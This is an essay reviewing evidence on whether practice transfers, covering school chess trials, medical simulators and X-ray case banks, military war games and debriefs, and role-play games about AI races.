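Transfer means improvement on tasks a person did not practise. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, as when puzzles help someone in a tournament game. Far transfer is improvement on dissimilar ones, as when chess helps a child with mathematics.

Chess skill does not always carry over fully, even to other tasks on a chessboard. Bilalic et al. (2010) gave experts and novices search tasks that used the same chess positions. The experts outperformed the novices only when the task required them to recognise something specific to chess. Strong players also remember a position less well in mirror image, which suggests that many of the patterns they have learned are tied to particular squares.

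Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will improve children's thinking, and studies of these lessons test far transfer. Sala and Gobet's *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016) pooled 24 studies with 5,221 participants. Children who learned chess scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills, and 0.43 higher in studies with at least 25 hours of lessons. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools* compares this effect with a median of 0.40 for educational interventions in general, so chess would be a fairly ordinary intervention even if the whole effect were real.

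Chess itself probably isn't the cause of the gains. Nearly all of the 24 studies compared chess students with children who carried on as usual, but any new activity with an enthusiastic instructor may raise test scores for a while. An active control group allows for this by giving the other children something equally novel to do. Only one study had such a group, and it found no difference between those children and the ones who learned chess. A later analysis found that the benefits shrank as the quality of the studies rose. Learning & the Brain's *Play More Chess, Get More Smarts?* quotes its conclusion that, against active controls, the effects were "minimal or null".

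In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) ran two experiments comparing children who learned chess with children who learned another board game and children who learned neither. The first experiment had 233 children, with 25 hours of chess instruction for the chess group and draughts as the other game. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem solving afterwards. The second experiment used Go instead of draughts and also found no significant difference, but it had only 52 children.

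These experiments could have missed a small benefit. Even if its three groups were equal in size, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. But a much larger trial makes a useful benefit look unlikely. John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to give pupils 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had learned chess were no better at mathematics. The control group was passive, which should have favoured chess, so this result is stronger evidence against a benefit.

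Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues found in *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* that chess players tend to outscore non-players on tests of cognitive skills related to intelligence. Given the school trials, it is more likely that people with stronger skills are drawn to chess and stay with it than that chess improves those skills. Many good researchers enjoy puzzles, but this may likewise reflect who is drawn to puzzles rather than a benefit of solving them.

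### Would physics or logic puzzles make a better researcher?

Some alignment researchers practise on hard physics problems to improve their thinking, and logic puzzles appeal for a similar reason. The chess evidence suggests that such practice will mostly improve their skill at those kinds of problems rather than their thinking in general.

The comparison is inexact because the school trials gave children 25 or 30 hours of beginners' chess, and adults who spend 200 hours on physics problems might gain more. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century that transfer depends on what two tasks share, and physics has more in common with research than chess has with school mathematics. Solving a physics problem can involve building a simplified model, making a rough estimate and checking whether the answer is possible. A researcher who is bad at these things could get better at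 them and then use them at work.

But solving a physics problem has very little in common with choosing a project. Whoever set the problem has picked the question, left out most of the irrelevant information and made sure there is an answer. A researcher choosing between two six-month projects has to pick the question and sort out the relevant information alone, and the question may have no answer. Practice on set problems may help with the analysis once a project is under way, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the choice of project.

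Anyone who disagrees could run the kind of trial that was eventually run on chess teaching. Half the researchers would work on physics problems, and the other half would spend the same hours on an equally demanding task, such as predicting the results of real experiments before reading them. Both groups would then be tested on research decisions that neither had practised.

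## Do simulated patients and case sets improve diagnosis?

Diagnosis resembles research more than chess does. A doctor has to decide which patients need a closer look, with no guarantee that anything is wrong, and often never finds out whether the decision was right.

Suppose that over a year an emergency doctor sends home 200 children with sore ankles because their X-rays look normal, but ten of them have a fracture. Three of the ten heal without treatment, four end up with a family doctor or at another hospital, and three come back. The families of the seven who don't come back never call, and neither do the families of the 190 children without a fracture. Even if colleagues mention all three returning children, the doctor will think that 1.5% of these decisions were wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

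Doctors also have little control over which cases they learn from. Most medical students probably get no organised practice at reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019) observe in *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation* that students therefore depend on whatever cases turn up during their hospital placements. Learning this way is harder when a disease is rare. One radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* thought that becoming an expert takes reading at least 2,000 mammograms a year. Fewer than 1 in 100 women who attend screening have cancer, so 2,000 mammograms would include fewer than 20 cancers, and the radiologist may miss some of them without knowing it.

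Medical schools can get round this by simulating patients, or by collecting old cases whose answers someone has since confirmed.

### Simulators mostly train procedures

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees. All the studies compared training on simulators, which ranged from plastic models and mannequins to virtual reality, with no simulation training. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the average trained person did as well as someone at about the 84th percentile of the untrained group.

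| Outcome | Studies | Effect, all studies | Effect, randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Speed on a simulated task | 210 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique on a simulated task | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Quality of the finished task | 54 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Speed with real patients | 20 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Other behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Results for patients | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

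The randomised trials deserve more weight. Two-thirds of the 609 studies tested one group before and after training, so their results include anything else the trainees learned in the meantime. But the effects are large even in the randomised trials, and some of those effects are benefits to patients, such as fewer complications.

But most of the studies were about procedures. Keyhole surgery accounted for 158, resuscitation and trauma for 87, and examinations with a flexible scope for 72. Only 37 dealt with physical examination, which is probably the listed topic closest to diagnosis. Cook and colleagues also left out studies that used actors as patients or presented cases on an ordinary computer, which are the simulations most likely to train diagnosis. About 84% of the skill measures were taken on the same simulator the trainees had practised on, so they don't show whether the skill carried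 over even to a different simulator.

A more demanding comparison is with the training doctors would otherwise get. McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results*, found 14 studies of simulation that included deliberate practice, with 633 learners. Ten compared it with traditional clinical education and four with the trainees' own earlier scores. The pooled effect was 0.71. This is a correlation, so it is even more impressive than it looks beside the figures in the table. For two groups of equal size it converts to

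d = 2 × 0.71 / √(1 − 0.71²) ≈ 2.0

standard deviations. The evidence behind it is thin, though. Only six of the studies were randomised trials, and they had 129 participants between them.

Twelve of the 14 studies taught procedures such as stitching through a keyhole incision, restarting a heart or inserting a catheter. The other two taught learners to identify heart sounds and murmurs, which is part of diagnosis. McGaghie and colleagues say that their results do not cover medical decision-making or judgment under pressure, and that nobody knows whether deliberate practice suits those skills.

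There is good reason to expect a difference, because a trainee who ties a knot on a simulator can see straight away whether it holds, and can cut it and try again. A diagnosis feels much the same to the trainee whether it is right or wrong, so someone has to tell them the answer.

Trainees may also prefer a simulation to a lecture without learning more from it. *Effects on postgraduate-year-I residents of simulation-based learning compared to traditional lecture-style education* describes a trial at Okayama University Hospital that randomly assigned 76 new doctors to simulations or lectures, both taught by second-year doctors. Knowledge scores rose in both groups, and the gains did not differ significantly, but the simulation group rated both its own competence and the programme more highly than the lecture group did.

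### A session with a case bank

Radiologists have long kept files of instructive images for teaching. A digital case bank turns such a file into an exercise. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (2016), Boutis, Cano and colleagues built one from the X-rays of 234 children whose doctors had wanted to rule out a broken ankle. About 62% of the films were normal, similar to the proportion a specialist children's emergency department would see.

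Suppose the next case is a nine-year-old who fell at football and has pain over the outer ankle bone. The student reads the short history and looks at the ankle from three angles. A small piece of bone seems separate from the rest. The student has to choose between "definitely normal", "probably normal", "probably abnormal" and "definitely abnormal". The student picks "probably abnormal", marks the spot and submits the answer.

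The program immediately shows the radiologist's full report and, if the film is abnormal, outlines the problem area. This film is normal. The fragment is a secondary ossification centre, a separate island of growing bone that will later fuse with its neighbour. The student compares its smooth edge with the sharp edge of a fracture from an earlier case, then moves to the next film. People in the study spent about 28 seconds on a film before answering.

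The student has to answer before seeing the report, for the same reason that a chess player covers the master's moves. The confidence rating helps to separate lucky guesses from knowledge, and it can reveal a mismatch between confidence and accuracy that the score alone can't show. The 130 participants, most of them medical students, were right on 76% of normal films but only 52% of abnormal ones, where they also had to mark the fracture in the correct place. Yet they answered "definitely" about equally often for both, on roughly a third of films.

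The "confirmed" answer here is a radiologist's opinion, with a second specialist consulted in doubtful cases. That is probably good enough for diagnosing a broken ankle. Where experts disagree more, a case bank needs follow-up results or a scoring method that allows for disagreement among a panel of doctors.

### How much people learn, and how long it lasts

Eighteen paediatric trainees worked through all 234 ankle cases. They performed erratically on about the first 20, improved fastest between the 21st and the 50th, and were still improving slowly at the end. Over the whole set they found 60% of the abnormalities, which is a modest level of skill, but they spent only half a minute on each film, or less than two hours in total.

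A larger case bank gave bigger gains. In *Optimizing Radiology Resident Competency in Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation*, Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 100 trainee radiologists practise on 1,609 X-rays from six parts of the body, for a total of 48,166 readings. The share of fractures and dislocations they detected rose by 14.9 percentage points between their first 25 cases and their last 25. About 78% of the trainees reached the required standard for at least one part of the body, which took them a median of 173 cases, or about 42 minutes.

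The study had no comparison group, and part of the gain may be luck. The trainees continued until they met the standard, so their last 25 cases tended to include a good run. Someone whose accuracy stays at 80% will, by chance, get at least 23 of 25 right on about one set in ten. A fresh test a few weeks later would have removed this problem.

*The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019), a randomised trial, followed trainees for much longer. The 106 medical trainees practised on 80 elbow X-rays and took a 20-case test. Over the next year, some did nothing more, while the rest read 20 test cases every two months. The skill of those who did nothing more fell by 8.1% relative to the others, who showed no significant decline. Trainees who received feedback on some of these tests kept their skill no better than those who received none, but each of these groups had only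 20 to 22 people, so the trial could have missed a small difference.

This result is encouraging because trainees kept their skill for a year by reading only about 100 cases, which would take less than an hour at the pace of the ankle study. But the final test used elbow images, as the training had, so the trial doesn't show that the practice helps with wrists or changes what doctors do at work.

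### Should the cases come in mixed order?

Textbooks usually present a disease and then several examples of it. A student looking at the fourth example already knows the diagnosis and only has to find the signs. On a ward, the doctor sees the signs and has to work out the disease. Practice that mixes cases of different diseases should therefore prepare students better, but trials of it have had conflicting results.

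In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2003), Hatala, Brooks and Norman taught 66 first-year medical students to read ECGs in a two-hour session. All the students practised on the same 12 ECGs. Half practised on examples of each disease directly after learning about it. The others practised in mixed order after covering all the diseases, and compared each trace with the one before. On six new ECGs, the mixed group got 47% right and the other group 30%.

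Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, gave the final test after a delay and found the opposite. Shah, Sibbald and colleagues (2016), in *Online self‐study of chest X‐rays shows no difference between blocked and mixed*, found that neither schedule worked better.

| Trial | Students tested | Material | Time of test | Mixed practice | One disease at a time |
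|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatala and colleagues | 66 | ECGs | Same session | 47% | 30% |
| Shah and colleagues | 58 | Chest X-rays | Immediately | 55% | 58.5% |
| Shah and colleagues | 56 | Chest X-rays | Two weeks later | 54.5% | 56% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 51 | ECGs | Two to four weeks later | 24% | 34% |

None of these trials is strong. Hatala and colleagues assigned students by teaching session, so their trial was not strictly randomised. In the trial by Monteiro and colleagues, 29 of the 80 students did not take the final test, and a few had switched groups to suit their timetables. The students also had to learn 19 possible answers from only two or three practice examples of each, and they averaged only 27% on the final test. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that mixing may help only after people have a reasonable grasp of the material. This would be consistent with all three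 results, but it needs to be tested in a separate trial.

Spacing looks more useful than mixing. Monteiro and colleagues taught some students in one long session and others in three sessions held a week apart. The students with spaced sessions scored 52%, against 42% for the others, on the tests at the end of each part, and 34% against 24% weeks later.

Whatever order suits beginners, the final test has to mix the cases. Otherwise it can't show whether someone can tell one disease from another.

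### When half the cases are sick

Case banks usually contain a far higher proportion of diseased patients than a doctor sees at work. Suppose a doctor flags 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. In a bank of 1,000 cases, half of them diseased, the doctor correctly flags 450 patients and wrongly flags 50, so nine in ten flags are correct.

Now the same doctor sees 1,000 patients in a clinic where 2% have the disease. There are 20 sick patients, of whom the doctor flags 18, and 980 healthy ones, of whom the doctor flags 98. The chance that a flagged patient is sick is

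(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

or about 16%. The doctor is exactly as good at reading the signs as before, but someone who has come to trust nine alarms in ten will now be wrong about most of them.

The mix of normal and abnormal images in the bank can also change how people read them. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 103 third-year medical students to practise on 20 chest X-rays, of which 30% or 70% were normal. All the students watched the same video lesson and, after a five-minute break, took a test of 20 films, 60% of them normal. Those who had practised on mostly abnormal films found 97% of the abnormal films but recognised only 56% of the normal ones. For those who had practised on mostly normal films, the figures were about 89% and 70%.

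The two groups named the disease about equally well, with 53% and 51% of diagnoses correct. So one group had mainly learned to call a film abnormal more readily. If the students behaved the same way in a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, the results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| Films used in practice | Sick patients found, out of 20 | Healthy patients flagged, out of 980 | Share of alarms that are right |
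|---|---|---|---|
| 30% normal | 19.4 | 431 | 4.3% |
| 70% normal | 17.9 | 299 | 5.6% |

Practice on mostly normal films would avoid about 87 false alarms for every additional sick patient missed. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the disease. It would be terrible if the missed patient had a collapsed lung and a false alarm led only to a second look, but better if every false alarm led to a biopsy.

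Experience may not cure the problem, even though these students were beginners and 20 films is very little practice. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (Littlefair), radiologists read chest images under different descriptions of where the images came from. They wrongly flagged more healthy people when the images were described as coming from a cancer setting than from visa screening. Expectations affect experts too, which is useful if the expectations match the clinic but harmful if they come from a training set.

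Scores are also misleading when a test bank contains too many abnormal images. Hardy, Flintham and Lewis (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, compared radiographers' results on a bank with the usual surplus of abnormal images and on one that matched a clinical workload. The radiographers detected 87.1% of the abnormalities in the first bank and 78.5% in the second. A hospital that relied on the first figure would expect its radiographers to miss about 13 of every 100 abnormalities, when they would actually miss more than 21.

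However, a case bank can't just match the clinic's rate of disease. At a rate of 2%, a student would have to read 2,500 films to see 50 sick patients, which would take about 19 hours at 28 seconds each. Boutis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which practice with more normal films led to more missed fractures, and the best mix was 50% to 70% abnormal. They argue that beginners need plenty of normal films because they don't yet know how much healthy bones vary, while more experienced learners could use a higher share of abnormal films with a few difficult normal ones.

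It would make sense to teach with a set of cases in which disease is common, then finish with a long run of cases with disease at the rate the doctor will see in practice. The learner should also be told that rate. A case set for researchers would need the same care, because published papers are mostly about ideas that worked. A trainee who practised only on published projects would learn to expect success and would rarely see what an unpromising project looks like at the start.

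### Teaching the reasoning as well as the answer

Students may learn from a confirmed diagnosis that they were wrong without learning why. Structured reflection is a way to find out. The student writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected but are missing. The student does the same for one or two alternatives, then ranks all the diagnoses.

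In experiments by the medical education researcher Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, medical students practised on written cases either by reflecting on them or by simply giving a diagnosis. When they diagnosed new cases of the same diseases a week later, the students who had reflected did better. The delay makes this result more persuasive than an immediate test would. But reflection takes longer than a quick diagnosis, so it should be compared with using the extra time to see more cases. Seeing more cases might well teach more in a field with thousands of X-rays to practise on, but in a field with 30 good cases, it is worth learning as much as possible from each one.

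Researchers could easily borrow this procedure. After a surprising result, they could list what they would expect to see if the effect were real and what they would expect if it came from a bug, then check which of these observations are missing.

Another approach is to teach doctors about cognitive biases, such as the tendency to stop looking once one explanation seems to fit. The results have mostly been weak. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students on an emergency medicine placement to recognise and guard against these biases. The trained students did no better on test cases than untrained students.

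A doctor who remembers to ask "what else could it be?" still has to think of an alternative. If they have never learned that a blood clot in the lung can look like pneumonia, they will not think of the clot, however carefully they reflect. Structured reflection at least makes students search through the details of a particular case, which exposes gaps in their knowledge of specific diseases.

### Patients on a screen

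Reading X-rays and ECGs trains only part of diagnosis, because somebody has already decided which test to order. To practise the earlier steps, a student needs a patient who answers questions. Schools have long used actors for this, as well as "virtual patients", which are computer programs that present a case in stages and let the student choose what to ask and which tests to run. Cook and colleagues mention a separate meta-analysis that found large benefits from virtual patients, but again compared with no teaching.

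Virtual patients that work from a menu show students questions they might not have thought to ask, such as whether the patient has travelled recently. A language model can remove the menu by playing the patient from a written script and answering whatever the student types or says. The school puts the true diagnosis in the script, so there is a definite answer, and the model can then act as a tutor and point out what the student forgot to ask. This would make practice at history-taking almost as easy to get as chess puzzles.

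The main risk is that the model playing the patient will get symptoms wrong. No script covers every question, and when the model has to improvise, it may report a symptom the disease doesn't cause or omit one it nearly always causes. The student would then learn a false cue from a convincing simulation. Teachers could reduce the risk by basing scripts on real patients' records and checking a sample of the conversations.

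Trials of such systems should measure diagnostic accuracy as well as students' confidence and their ratings of realism. The Okayama doctors felt more competent after simulation, but their knowledge had improved no more than the lecture group's. A better trial would give the comparison group the same number of hours with ordinary written cases, then test everyone a few weeks later on real cases with confirmed diagnoses. The examiners should also be independent of the model. If one language model plays the patient, tutors the student and marks the test, scores may rise only because students have learned which answers that model marks highly.

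## Do war games improve decisions?

Officers have to make decisions against an enemy commander who, unlike a broken ankle, reacts, hides and tries to mislead. They may also retire without ever facing one. Armies have used games to practise these decisions for about two centuries. Walters (2021), in *Wargaming in Professional Military Education*, recounts how the Prussian chief of staff, at first sceptical, watched a demonstration in 1824 and promised to recommend the game to the whole army.

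### The parts of a war game

The US Naval War College, which teaches career officers, uses a board game called War at Sea. In one scenario, students refight the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf between the American and Japanese navies off the Philippines. They split into two teams, and each plans a campaign for its side. A U.S. Navy report on an early trial calls it a "two room" game, because neither team can see what forces the other has or where they are.

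Every turn, each team decides where to move, where to search and whether to fire. Umpires collect the orders, tell each team what its scouts have found, and work out the results of any battle. Suppose the American team sends its carriers north after Japanese carriers, as Admiral Halsey did in 1944. If the Japanese carriers are bait, the team may find out a turn later, when Japanese battleships appear near the landing beaches it has left exposed. After the last turn, players and instructors hold a debrief, a guided review of the decisions and the reasons for them.

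A tactical decision game is much shorter than a full war game and has no live opponent. The player reads about a military situation, studies a sketch map and has a few minutes to write orders. Experts then compare different answers, but usually nobody plays out the battle. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, value these exercises because full war games take so much time and effort that officers get little repetition. An instructor can also turn a tactical decision game into a small war game. In the version Walters describes, the instructor picks one student's orders, makes the other students that student's subordinates, and plays the enemy.

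Without an opponent or an umpire, students don't find out whether their plans would have worked. Instructors seldom score the plans, and experts often disagree about which is best. Biggs and Anderson note that experts may find it easier to agree on what an officer should not do. They suggest starting beginners with a checklist, so that a student loses a point for overlooking the available artillery, for example. This shows students what they missed, but a plan could meet every item on the checklist and still be bad.

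### Fast feedback from a model

A war game gives players results within minutes, but as with any simulation, they may learn the designer's errors, and here the umpire's too.

Walters teaches with Battle for Moscow, a simple game about the German advance in 1941. Many students attack in both the north and the south, as the German army did. Others notice that the south has more open country and send all their armoured forces there, which looks like a clever improvement. In the debrief they learn that the real commanders didn't do this because the German army was already struggling to supply its troops and had too little time to bring its two advances together. The game doesn't fully reproduce these constraints, so a student who skipped the debrief could learn a false lesson.

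More practice would make that lesson harder to unlearn. Suppose a bold attack would succeed 30% of the time in real battles but 60% of the time under the game's rules, while a cautious plan would succeed 45% of the time in both. Someone who tried each plan 40 times in the game would see about 24 bold attacks and 18 cautious plans succeed, and would sensibly learn to prefer the bold attack. In real battles, only about 12 of 40 bold attacks would succeed.

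A debrief can correct only the errors that somebody in the room knows about. Seapower's *Gaming to Win and Learn at Sea Air Space* gives an example from the Cold War. Taps on undersea cables revealed that the Soviet submarine fleet's main job was to defend missile submarines and protect the country from nuclear attack by sea. Until then, it had seemed obvious that the fleet was built to cut Allied supply routes across the Atlantic, as Germany's had been. A war game built on that assumption would have rewarded officers for preparing to fight the wrong campaign.

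A live opponent helps a little, because a classmate may try something the game's designer never considered. But classmates have usually had the same training and may share the same false beliefs about the enemy.

### What the Navy's evidence measured

The most famous claim for naval war games comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet. He later said that between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. Rubel, a retired captain who once chaired the college's wargaming department, says a "learning culture" in the prewar Navy prepared it to fight Japan and the German U-boats. His claim is about the whole institution, and games were only one part of it.

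The people who held these views knew the Navy well, but their views can't show what the games contributed, because nobody can compare the Navy with an otherwise identical one that played no games. Also, if officers play a war in enough different ways, some of the games will resemble what later happens.

Amanda Rosen and Lisa Kerr collected better evidence on War at Sea between 2021 and 2023. The college assigned students to seminars largely at random, but instructors chose whether to use the game, and about half of the 17 seminars used it. Students answered factual questions about Leyte Gulf before the teaching began and again after studying the battle in the usual way. Those in seminars that used the game answered questions a third time after playing. *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr 2024), a follow-up to that study, reports that players did significantly better after the game than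 before it, and better than students who had not played.

The game probably did help students learn about the battle, but the comparison favoured it. Planning, playing and debriefing typically added six hours to the usual lessons, and six more hours of almost any teaching about Leyte Gulf might have raised scores. Instructors who chose the game may also have been more enthusiastic teachers. The questions tested only knowledge of that battle, so a student could explain why chasing the Japanese carriers was a mistake and still fall for a similar decoy in the next game.

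Rosen and Kerr asked students to rank the stages of the game by how much they had learned from each. Playing came first with an average rank of 1.6, then preparation at 1.9, and the debrief last at 2.5. These rankings reflect students' opinions, and the study did not compare games with and without a debrief, so it can't show whether the debrief improved learning.

Opinions of the game as a whole were very favourable. Before the course, 14 of the 35 students who later played (40%) put activities such as war games among their top three of eight ways of learning. Afterwards, 77% did. Preferences changed little among students who had not played, though only 27 of those 63 answered the second survey. Players also agreed that the game had improved their decision making, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5.

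But students are poor judges of how much they have learned. Rosen and Kerr themselves cite a study of Harvard physics classes in which students learned more from active lessons but felt they had learned less. The department was convinced enough to make war games compulsory in every seminar, so it can no longer compare students who play with those who don't.

### Marines who preferred the computer

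*Leveraging Commercial Video Game Technology to Improve Military Decision Skills* (Baxter, Ross and colleagues, 2004) came closer to measuring decisions. Its participants were 14 students on a US Marine course for platoon sergeants. Seven practised with tactical decision games on paper. They had 15 minutes to make a plan, which they presented on a sand table and defended against "what if" questions. The other seven split into two teams that fought each other in a computer game, mostly using the same scenarios.

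Before and after the training, every student also planned a response to a written scenario. An expert who didn't know which group each student was in rated the plans on four themes of tactical thinking. These themes came from the same research as the US Army's Think Like a Commander programme.

| Average rating | Computer game | Paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Students: "often boring" | 2.29 | 3.86 |
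| Students: would like more sessions | 4.43 | 2.86 |
| Expert: use of terrain, after training | 1.71 | 2.43 |
| Expert: total for four themes, before training | 10.14 | 11.57 |
| Expert: total for four themes, after training | 9.00 | 9.71 |

The computer group enjoyed the training more and thought it had taught them more about terrain, but the expert judged that the paper group used terrain better. In one session the paper group also gave better reasons for their plans and predicted the next 20 to 30 minutes of the battle more accurately, possibly because they had to think through how it would unfold, while the computer group was shown. The instructors added that students at the computer sometimes "just wanted to kill" and so lost sight of the lesson.

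These results are fragile because each group had only seven people, so one or two unusual students could produce such a difference. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance. Total ratings fell in both groups after the training. Baxter and colleagues suspect that the students were tired after a long day, though the second scenario may have been harder. Since every student had some training, the pilot can't show that either kind improved decisions. The pilot is still a good reason not to choose a training method by asking trainees which they liked.

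### Simulation games compared with other teaching

There is more data on computer-based simulation games in general. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) pooled 65 studies with 6,476 trainees. The games had to put trainees in an artificial setting where they made decisions and learned the consequences, but many were very different from war games. In an example from Sitzmann's (2010) short summary, employees of an ice cream chain practised scooping the right portions.

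Trainees who played had 11% higher factual knowledge, 14% higher skill-based knowledge and 9% higher retention than other trainees. Their confidence in their own ability rose more, by 20%. The true gains are probably smaller, because Sitzmann found strong evidence that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

The comparison groups also differed, with some doing another activity instead of the game and others having less teaching. When the other activity engaged trainees actively, they learned more than those who played the game. This would fit the Marine pilot, where the paper exercise required as much thought as the computer game. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from making people commit to decisions, which an instructor can also do on paper.

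Sitzmann also found that entertaining features, such as playing a character in a fantasy world, made no difference to learning. Games helped more when they supplemented other teaching and when trainees could play as often as they wanted. Unlimited play is hard to offer with a full war game, which an organiser may be able to run only once or twice a year.

### What a debrief adds

The evidence is better for the debrief than for the game itself. The US Army has used debriefs for decades and calls them "after-action reviews". Participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why, and what they would do differently.

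*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. To count as a debrief, a session had to involve people actively in examining a particular event, and its purpose had to be to improve performance rather than appraise it. It also had to use more than one source of information, such as teammates' accounts or a video. A coach telling someone how to improve did not qualify. The average session lasted 18 minutes.

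The table gives effects in standard deviations. Three samples had extremely large effects, so the last column leaves them out.

| Type of debrief | Samples | Effect, all samples | Effect without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| After simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| After real tasks | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
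| Team debrief, measuring the team's performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief, measuring individuals' performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall effect of 0.67 standard deviations as a 25% improvement, meaning that an average person would move from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 75th. That could mean 25% fewer mistakes or 2% fewer, depending on the task. Sitzmann's percentages also look like percentile gains, in which case a 14% gain would be about 0.36 standard deviations.

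In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, and people often do better at a second attempt anyway. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group showed a similar benefit (0.72, or 0.52 without outliers), so practice alone is unlikely to explain it. Many of those studies did not assign people to groups at random, so the exact size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain.

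It is less clear how to run a debrief. Debriefs with a facilitator appeared to work better, but only two samples lacked one. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur pooled 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79, though that average combined performance with other outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021) summarises its findings: teams working on team performance learned more when they led their own reviews, while individuals learned more when a subject expert led them. Recordings and other objective records helped, especially for teams. The amount of structure didn't seem to matter.

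Nearly all of this evidence is about how well people perform in training, often on an exercise much like the one they have just discussed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave open whether someone who debriefs with one team carries the lessons to the next. A debrief could make a crew much better at handling a simulated engine fire without improving its members' other decisions.

### Games about AI crises

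Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about governments and companies competing to build very advanced AI. It began as free-form role-play, and its results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) acknowledge in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. The designers later added rules. Two teams now play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides up its research effort and can take two policy actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. The team can keep these decisions secret. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

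*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Companies usually raced one another, spying was common, and agreements to slow down were hard to reach and easy to break. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although many players knew a good deal about AI safety and the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost every game.

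This pattern may reflect how games work as much as how AI companies behave. Players had victory conditions, and nobody would die if they gambled and lost. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take fast progress seriously. Actual progress later turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game, judged its results and wrote the paper, and that they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also say that running the games made them much more worried about war between states over AI, and more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race. They may have learned something true, or come to believe the assumptions built into their own game. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as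 careful about safety as the American one, but most of the games took place in Britain, the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Many players were less comfortable in the Chinese roles, so the games mostly show how Western players imagine China would behave.

The AI Futures Project runs similar exercises based on AI 2027, its detailed 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Players take roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company or the AI systems themselves, and continue from a point in the story. The group also drew on such exercises when writing the scenario. A later session that ends much as the story does adds little support for the forecast, because the same assumptions shaped both.

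Neither paper on Intelligence Rising tests whether players make better decisions afterwards. The earlier one reports that most players wanted to play again, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a forthcoming evaluation of participants. As with chess or physics problems, a study that could show an effect on judgment would need to compare players with people who spent the same hours on something else, such as reading about and discussing the subject, and later test both groups on decisions they hadn't practised.

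### Options, coordination and judgment

People who run war games often hope to achieve several things at once, and the evidence needed for each is different.

War games can be used to discover options. A game succeeds if it produces one good idea that nobody had thought of, even if the other ideas are useless. Errors in the game's model matter less for this use, because someone can check the idea outside the game. Role-play may also help people anticipate what others will do. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts poorly when they imagined themselves in the other person's place. Groups that acted out the roles and negotiated with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

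Teams can also use games to rehearse coordination. An AI company could act out the theft of a model and discover that its security team has no authority to shut down the affected servers at night. It could fix this the next day and repeat the exercise to test the fix. The debrief studies apply most directly here, because the aim is for the same team to do better at nearly the same task. The computer group in the Marine pilot also rated their training higher for coordination with teammates (4.00 against 2.86), though this was again their own opinion.

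Training judgment is harder, partly because a long game contains few decisions. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising averaged about four and a half hours. If a game has six turns, a team takes 12 policy actions in that time, and two or three players share responsibility for each action. Dice and three other teams also affect the results, so it is hard for any one player to learn which actions were wise. In the same time, students could play three tactical decision games of the kind the Marines used, in which every student has to produce a plan and defend it.

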